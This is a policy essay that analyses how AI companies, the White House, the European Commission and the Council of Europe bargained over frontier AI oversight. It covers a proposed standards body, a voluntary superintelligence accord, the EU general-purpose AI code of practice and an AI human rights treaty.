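The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was openly released. Companies would voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, looking for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. At first it would design the tests with the companies, but later it would write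 its own and keep them secret. Once the procedure was shown to work, companies would have to pass the tests before releasing a frontier model in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Companies would provide most of the money, while the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis did not specify the number of seats or a voting rule. The comparison with FINRA is loose because FINRA seldom examines financial products before firms sell them, whereas this body's main job would be to examine models before release.

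Senior officials presented a FINRA-style plan to President Trump in mid-August, and separately to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Politico story retold in Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. Trump then telephoned Zuckerberg. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another anonymous source, who was briefed on the call, said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop it and only wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Zuckerberg argued in a public essay in August that a policy that delayed a model's release by even a month would put American leadership over China at risk. Hassabis's review could take about that long.

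The White House was also considering a softer option. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper that also drew on Politico, reported that David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March, proposed it and that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it.

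### Amodei's call and Zuckerberg's answer

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He was most concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He also wanted the companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call within hours.

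Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing a standards body by then, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Zuckerberg answered the same day in a post on X, which Thomas reported for Reuters. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so without waiting for others. He argued that a lab that neglects alignment will lose customers to more trustworthy rivals, and that one whose models cause harm will face "significant" liability. As an example, he said Meta had postponed its Muse AI agent to make it more secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before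 we would," he wrote.

These incentives work for harms that a court can trace to one company or that drive its customers away. Amodei was worried about a different problem, that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each lab may keep racing even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The Muse example does not resolve this problem, because postponing one product hurts a company much less than letting its rivals build better models first. Meta may also have had a competitive motive, since a coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the companies' existing ranking.

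Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a similar position. At a meeting of AI executives that King Charles III convened in Scotland that month, Huang argued that safety was each company's own responsibility and no reason for a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026). Days later he told an interviewer that if labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells the chips labs use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

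### A standards authority without the government

The three companies had wanted a body with federal oversight. On 24 September The Information reported that they would go ahead without that oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises the report, adds that the working group disagreed on whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that the government's testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and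 Innovation, had enough resources.

Apart from OpenAI's confirmation that the companies were working together, almost all of this account comes from unnamed sources, including the claim that the White House demanded industry consensus. That claim is the most important one for understanding the bargaining, but the summary doesn't date the demand, so it may have come before or after Zuckerberg's public refusal.

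Published reports name possible leaders but do not specify seats or voting rules. The shortlists included both Republicans and Democrats, possibly because some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads the nonprofit testing organisation METR.

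The missing rules matter because the authority would have few members. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so hardly any single firm can hold it up by objecting. If the three founders had one vote each and decided by simple majority, two could outvote the third, while unanimity would give each a veto. If Meta, Nvidia and xAI later joined on equal terms, a simple majority would require four of the six votes, so either the founders or the newcomers could block any proposal by voting together. Adding three independent experts would raise the threshold to five of nine votes, and neither group of companies could then block a proposal without two of the experts. Independent members of the kind Hassabis suggested could therefore decide most disputes between the two groups.

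### From a state dinner to an accord

On 24 September, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the main AI companies could all accept, and sent other executives a draft before their next meeting with Trump. Huang helped win them over, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

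Gold had one unnamed source for this account, and two others confirmed it. Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg credited the group, telling reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The evidence that he circulated a draft is fairly good, but nobody has published the draft, so outsiders cannot see what the others changed.

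Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September, after lunch at the White House. The executives were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the roughly 300-word text, including the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

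The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

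Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it set no penalties or dates. Dates followed on 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, takes these commitments from a White House statement. They remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit.

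### Which demands survived

| Question | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models before release? | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside organisations, perhaps also the authority | Each company |
| Who audits? | Outside auditors assist the body | Auditors who meet the authority's criteria | An external auditor that each company hires |
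| Who enforces? | A body under federal oversight | Unknown | Each company's own board committee |
| What is binding? | Nothing at first, later a test that models must pass before release in the US | Unknown | Nothing |
| Could it coordinate a slowdown? | Yes | No report of such a power | No |
| Who has seats? | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others | Unknown | There is no common body, only regular meetings |

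The accord kept outside scrutiny and left open the possibility of a later law. Its regular meetings on standards met part of Amodei's request for coordination. It dropped the coordinated slowdown, government testing and the 30-day review.

The auditors' job also changed. Hassabis wanted outsiders to test the models, but auditors under the accord check whether a company's safeguards work as the company intends. A company could therefore pass by carrying out a safety plan that is too weak. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass after very different checks. The Standards Authority could fill this gap if it launches, because it plans to set qualifications for auditors. But the accord would not require Meta to choose an auditor that meets criteria written by its rivals.

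OpenAI and Anthropic conceded little on board oversight, since both already had safety committees linked to their boards.

### How a refusal became a draft

If the White House did insist on consensus, Meta had a de facto veto over government backing for the authority, because the three founders could hardly claim that the industry agreed while one of its largest model developers objected in public. Smaller companies had no such power, since the White House could ignore their objections and still say that the industry had agreed.

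How much one refusal can block also depends on what the agreement contains. Suppose five labs would each gain 3 points if all of them slowed down, but a lab that slowed down while a rival kept racing would lose 5. If one lab refuses, the other four would be worse off slowing down. But if a lab loses 1 point by hiring an auditor and gains 2 in public trust, whatever its rivals do, each lab will hire one. The accord consists mostly of promises of this second kind.

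Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This did not stop the accord, which required no minimum number of signatories and applied to whoever signed. Trump had the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which was enough to present it as an industry agreement. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is known to have argued against it at the lunch. A public objection from either might have caused more trouble than a missing signature, but the others could still have gone ahead.

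The proposer and veto model suggests how much Meta could gain by writing the draft itself. On a scale from 0 (no common rules) to 10 (compulsory testing with the power to slow the industry down), suppose Meta's ideal is 2 and the three founders' ideal is 8. If the founders write the proposal, they can get Meta to accept 4. If Meta writes it, it can offer 2, which the founders will prefer to no common rules.

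The public texts fit this reading quite well. The accord's sentence on each company's responsibility is close to what Zuckerberg posted two weeks earlier. In the same post, he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said Meta already used them in several areas, so he was asking his rivals to agree to something Meta said it was largely doing.

The reference to future laws fits less well. Earlier in the year, Sacks had objected even to voluntary government reviews because they might become compulsory, according to Tech Policy Press. A company that wanted no regulation would have left the sentence out. Someone else may have asked for it, or Zuckerberg may have offered it to get Amodei's signature. The concession also gave up little, because Congress could pass such a law with or without the accord. Gold (2026) noted in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*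 that executives were by then bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. Companies that expect stricter laws have a reason to show that they can police themselves.

Signing also left the three founders free to launch the authority on their own. Anthropic could add the accord's commitments to its own plans and lose nothing except, perhaps, some of the public pressure for stronger ones.

### Was Meta's refusal decisive?

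The main rival explanation is that the administration did not want the authority. The Information reported that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*). Trump's public remarks also support this explanation. On 14 September he played down the dangers of AI, said the US already had guardrails and suggested that doubts about AI would help China. If most officials agreed with him, the demand for consensus was a polite refusal, and the authority would have failed even with Meta's support.

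An episode in May shows how a company's objections can combine with opposition inside the government. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI models on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded it to cancel, according to unnamed sources quoted by Semafor, which attributes their success to sympathetic officials in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the order's voluntary vetting of models. Trump told reporters only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

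Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls were enough to halt the order, even though it claimed no mandatory authority. But the White House released a version of it on 2 June. Several senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted the government to act because they regarded the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security emergency. The objectors delayed the order and may have changed it, but they did not prevent it. The September plan seems to have had fewer supporters inside the government.

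On this evidence, the administration's reluctance probably mattered more than Meta's refusal, though the refusal gave reluctant officials a good reason to do nothing. An administration that badly wanted the authority could have set one up and let Meta decide whether to join. The three founders could not create federal oversight without the government, however many companies supported them. A dissenting company with allies in the White House could therefore help to stop a plan that needed the government's agreement.

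Antitrust law may also help explain why the accord contains no slowdown. Competitors that agree to slow their work may break the law, and Amodei had asked for permission so that rivals could coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He did not name Anthropic. His attitude could explain the missing slowdown, since even a unanimous industry would have needed the government's permission. It does not explain why common testing disappeared, because the accord has competitors meet regularly to agree on standards, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that helped set its deadlines.

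Smaller developers have their own reason to distrust the authority. If three leading companies decide who may audit a model and which tests count, they can write requirements that suit their own budgets, so critics may see a cartel forming. Vice President JD Vance gave a related warning that calls for more regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would benefit from it, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. Hassabis had partly addressed this concern by exempting startups and universities whose models were not at the frontier, but a growing company could still cross that threshold and become subject to rules its competitors had written.

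Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, is in that exposed position because it belongs to neither the three-company group nor the accord. It does accept some joint commitments. In November it signed the Paris Call, an international declaration whose company signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. An objection from a company of Cohere's size would probably not have stopped the authority, since the founders went ahead even without Meta. But it could have helped officials who already disliked the plan, because a competitor's complaint is harder to dismiss as hostility to safety rules.

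### Who is in neither arrangement

Microsoft and Amazon are the largest American companies missing from both arrangements, although they have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Chinese developers are missing too. Hassabis's tests would have applied to their frontier models once passing the tests became a condition of release in the US, whereas the accord covers only companies that chose to sign it. Other governments are not part of either arrangement, though a week before the accord, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced AI.

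No consumer group, trade union or university signed the accord, and no report says that any of them will have a seat on the authority. Hassabis wanted representatives of open-source AI on his board, but accounts of the later plan do not mention them. The closest a nonprofit has come to a place is Barnes's inclusion on a shortlist of advisers, which the companies drew up. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not named anyone or explained how it would work. For now, the auditors are the only outsiders with a defined role under the accord, and each company hires its own.

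## Consultation without a vote: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drawing on comments from about a thousand participants. None of the participants had a vote, but Google had leverage that a children's rights charity lacked, because the European Commission wanted Google to sign the code and the company could refuse.

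### What the code is for

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on them. The AI Act requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*. These risks are specific to the capabilities of such models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

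Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which should give them more predictability and less paperwork. Signing gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard because, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As with standards, a company that does not sign must prove its compliance another way.

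### Who held the pen

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. The experts wrote every draft, so they had most of the control over the agenda. The AI Office and a board of EU governments then judged whether the final code was adequate.

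The experts received 427 submissions before they began drafting, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Because there was no vote, a proposal did not need a minimum level of support, and the experts could follow one submission even if three hundred others opposed it.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, counted 15 American companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand, and during the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop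 only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation relies partly on anonymous participants who were unhappy with the process, but the European Commission confirms the main point. When it published the third draft, it offered dedicated workshops to providers, while the chairs were still only planning to invite civil society organisations.

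Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that the other participants heavily outweighed the model providers. Providers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, but their small number mattered little because nobody voted, and they had the easiest access to the people writing the text.

### Two disputes, four versions

| Version | Discrimination | External assessment before release |
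|---|---|---|
| First draft (late 2024) | On the list of systemic risks | Too weak for some participants, while others wanted it to be voluntary |
| Second draft (comments by 15 January 2025) | On the mandatory list if "large-scale" and "illegal" | Required only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| Third draft (comments by 30 March 2025) | On an optional list | Stronger requirement, but only for risks the provider has identified |
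| Final text (10 July 2025) | Not on the mandatory list, but providers must consider it | Required unless the model is no riskier than a suitable reference model, or no qualified evaluator can be found |

The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted to broaden the entry by removing the words "large-scale" (CDT, 2024). It argued that there was serious evidence of bias in existing models and that the drafters had given too much weight to theoretical catastrophes.

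The chairs kept the qualifier in the second draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five mandatory risks, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and a weaker list of additional risks, such as privacy infringements and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. Google and Microsoft then asked EU governments, in identical wording, to have discrimination moved to the weaker list, and the chairs moved it there in the third draft.

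The sequence suggests that lobbying worked, but the chairs also had a legal argument. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and discrimination also occurs with smaller models. The chairs added that other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to the problem. They seem to have believed this, since they urged the Commission to apply the systemic risk rules only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities in their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

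CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered both arguments. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, so it does not cover companies that only develop models. Discrimination can also grow with a model's capabilities. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

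Rights groups then told the Commission in a public joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that "there has to be a limit to compromise". They said the chairs were under huge pressure to shorten the code to win signatures. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the AI Act, also expressed "great concern". The legislators' support probably helped more than the letter alone, because they could explain what they had meant by the law.

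The final text gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images. They then decide which of these are systemic. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, describes this as an attempt to "split the difference".

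Under the compromise, a company can put discrimination on its list, conclude that it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, and assess it no further. The third draft had required companies to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable. The rights groups therefore secured a compulsory first step, but not the full assessment that the second draft would have required.

### External testing survives

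The requirement for external assessment, by contrast, became weaker. After the first draft, companies warned that there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure could become a pre-release approval system. Others wanted mandatory testing. In the second draft, the chairs limited the requirement to models that might add new risks and to companies without the necessary expertise. They also made clear that a company could disagree with its assessors and release the model anyway.

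CDT disliked most of the third draft but welcomed its stronger requirement for external assessment. In the final text, external evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk unless the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company relying on the second exception must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

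Companies seem to have cared less about this requirement than about copyright. A nonprofit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". External testing was probably a side issue for most large developers, and the exceptions made it cheaper. Support from safety researchers among the participants and chairs also helped. But evaluators do not have to look for risks that a company has left out, so the companies' success on the risk list also limited what evaluators would test.

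### A signature instead of a veto

No company could stop the experts from finishing the code, but each could refuse to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. They also report that, late in the process, the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, so both had a stake in the code.

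A company's threat to refuse the code is more credible when proving compliance another way would be less of a burden. Suppose a company puts the burden of signing at 6 points and the burden of the alternative at 8. It should sign, so its threat to refuse is a bluff. But if it expects weak enforcement, the burden of the alternative may fall to 3, and it will refuse the same code. The US government helped make weak enforcement look likely. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported, and Bloomberg reported that it also pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

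Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have made the code, or even a stricter version of it, the official test of compliance without the companies' signatures. If it had been ready to do that, it would have had less reason to fear that companies would refuse to sign. But it was promoting Europe as a friendly place for AI, and a code without signatures from the largest developers would have looked like a failure.

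Meta went furthest in opposing the code. In a confidential lobby paper it called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and in February 2025 it announced that it would not sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist demanded significant changes first. The third draft included many changes that companies had wanted, but Meta still refused to sign the final text. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Google had also cast doubt on whether it would sign, and seems to have gained more from that than Meta did from refusing, because it kept the concessions and got the easier route to compliance.

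Unlike Russia's objection in Geneva, Meta's refusal to sign did not stop the code from applying to the companies that signed. A company that refuses exempts only itself from the code, and it must still comply with the AI Act.

### Taking one chapter and leaving the others

The final code has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

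Separate chapters make it harder to link issues. Suppose a company gains 3 points from signing the safety chapter and loses 2 from signing the copyright chapter. If it has to sign both or neither, it signs both and gains 1. If it can sign the chapters separately, it signs only the safety chapter and gains 3, and writers and musicians lose the copyright commitments it would have made under the package. Separate chapters can also help the Commission, because a company that gains 2 from the safety chapter and loses 3 from the copyright chapter would reject the package but sign the safety chapter alone.

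Letting companies sign chapters separately also weakens the drafters' bargaining position. They might have offered looser copyright rules in return for stricter testing, but a company could sign the looser copyright chapter and not the safety chapter. Few companies have signed only some of the chapters so far, perhaps because a partial signature attracts attention.

### What rights holders and campaigners could do

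Rights holders wanted companies to say which works they had used for training. Copyright was the "make or break" chapter for the business lobby group BusinessEurope. The second draft would have required companies to check the copyright status of data sets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof. In the third draft, the chairs asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". They also dropped a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright and asked instead for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

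Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she tried to identify her allies by writing down the names on her screen during meetings and looking them up afterwards. A company with a policy team could more easily work out who else was taking part.

Campaigners also disagreed about whether to stay. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others feared the text would get worse without them. One participant said staying let the drafters "rubber stamp" the result, but leaving might lower the minimum standards. The Partnership on AI had at least lost a member when Access Now left, but the code did not need campaigners as signatories, so they could withhold only their approval.

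### How much people usually get to decide

Other projects that consult people about AI often let them decide even less. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) searched computing libraries and the main AI conferences and reviewed 80 papers that used participatory methods to design AI systems. They classified each project by its purpose, what participants could influence, who took part and how, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

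All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and 8 let them influence the model itself, for example which data it used or how it weighed different errors. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects reported working with the same people more than once. No project let participants decide against using AI.

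The method partly explains that last result, because a project that dropped AI after talking to people would probably not have become a paper about designing an AI system. The review also depends on what researchers chose to write up. The interviews still support the general picture. Researchers described limited time and managers' targets, and one said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but that this was better than nothing.

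The people consulted on the EU code had more influence than most of those participants. They could comment on several drafts and argue about central questions, such as which risks companies had to assess. But the AI Act already allowed companies to sell these models in Europe if they met certain duties, so the consultation was about what those duties meant in practice.

### The case for consulting people without a vote

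Consultation can give drafters information they would not otherwise have. The first draft would have required companies to give the AI Office a safety report matching the one they used for their own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind each decision. The change made compliance easier for companies, but a rule that discouraged safety research would have been bad for everyone else too.

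Publishing successive drafts also lets outsiders see what the drafters change. In the second draft, the chairs explained many of their changes and described the demands on each side without naming who made them. CDT could compare the second and third drafts, show that discrimination had moved, and challenge the reasons within a week. Confidentiality rules prevent groups working on European AI standards from doing the same. This exposure seems to have had some effect, since the chairs restored a duty to consider fundamental rights in the final risk list after the protests.

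Exposure works less well once the text is no longer public. After comments on the third draft closed in March, the chairs worked on the final version in private. If a few companies saw it first, as Nemitz and Oueslati say, those companies could object to the last changes before anyone else.

### Since the code took effect

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Meta and Apple were still not on the list, although the AI Office had invited Apple to the provider workshops.

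The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, it cannot enforce them until August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. In late August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some asked about safety and external evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act requires these summaries whether or not a company signed the code, so rights holders may get more from the Act than they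 got from the code.

Campaigners have also made gains outside the code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside the code's four specified risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the EU's platform law, after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The investigation gives some support to the chairs' view that other laws can deal with such harms, but also to CDT's reply, because the law applied to X as a large platform. Since 2 December, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, which goes further than the risk assessments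 the campaigners had asked companies to do.

Signatories still have a say in what the code means. They meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, and at its July 2026 meeting the office explained how companies should monitor models after release and what they must tell rights holders about the web crawlers that collect their work, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Rights holders and campaigners are not signatories, so they again depend on others to raise their concerns. Meta gave up this way of influencing the code by refusing to sign.

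So far the Commission appears to have clarified the code without rewriting it. In October, its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. Under the third draft, an update would bind only the companies that signed it. If that still holds, Google and Microsoft would have to sign again to be bound by a new version that put discrimination back on the mandatory list.

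## Influence from outside the vote: the Council of Europe AI treaty

Google won changes to the EU's code of practice partly because the European Commission wanted its signature. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States had similar leverage over the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States had no vote in the committee that wrote the treaty, but most voting states wanted it to join, so they dropped automatic coverage of private companies.

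### Who could vote

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. It opens many of its treaties to non-member countries, and countries well beyond Europe have joined its convention on cybercrime.

The Council of Europe's member governments set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2022 to write the treaty. Each of the 46 members had a vote. Eleven other states took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay (Council of Europe, 2024). Another 68 observers represented civil society and industry. Observers could speak and suggest wording. The European Commission negotiated for the EU countries. The United Kingdom had a vote as a member, although some accounts of the talks list it as an observer.

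If the members had voted on a disputed clause, the 27 EU countries would have been a majority. Under a two-thirds threshold they would have been four votes short of the 31 needed, but any 16 of them could have blocked an alternative. The committee seems to have preferred general agreement to voting. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), even its non-binding method for assessing AI risks would need the agreement of every member with a vote. Britain could therefore block the method, while the United States, which had no vote, could not.

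### Should the treaty bind companies?

The first draft, from June 2022, applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compares the published drafts and finds that this wording was gone by July 2023. The December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) set out three options without naming the states behind them.

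| Text | Public bodies and companies working for them | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, June 2022 | Covered | Covered in the same way |
| December 2023, option A | Covered | Covered in the same way |
| December 2023, option B | Covered | Each state takes "appropriate steps" |
| December 2023, option C | Covered | Covered, but each state acts "progressively" |
| Final text, March 2024 | Covered | Each state must address the risks and declare how it will do so |

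The fullest account of the bargaining is Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on seven interviews, mostly with participants. The United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules for public bodies and their contractors, but not for companies in general. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Anyone could see that the American negotiators had no domestic law to build on, whereas nobody in Geneva could check the Russian negotiator's claim that he had no instructions.

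Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States. The law firm summary *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports that all five countries threatened not to sign the treaty if it covered companies.

The United States proposed an *opt-in*, which would bind a country's companies to the treaty only if its government chose to include them. The Commission wanted an *opt-out*, which would cover companies unless their government exempted them. Either rule would have let Washington leave its companies out, but an opt-out would have required it to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that an opt-in would spare the US government "significant public embarrassment".

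Commission officials argued that excluding companies would "undermine the treaty's effectiveness". They also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act. But the Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty, so the EU had less to lose from a weak text. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries preferred a treaty that many countries would join to a more ambitious one with few members.

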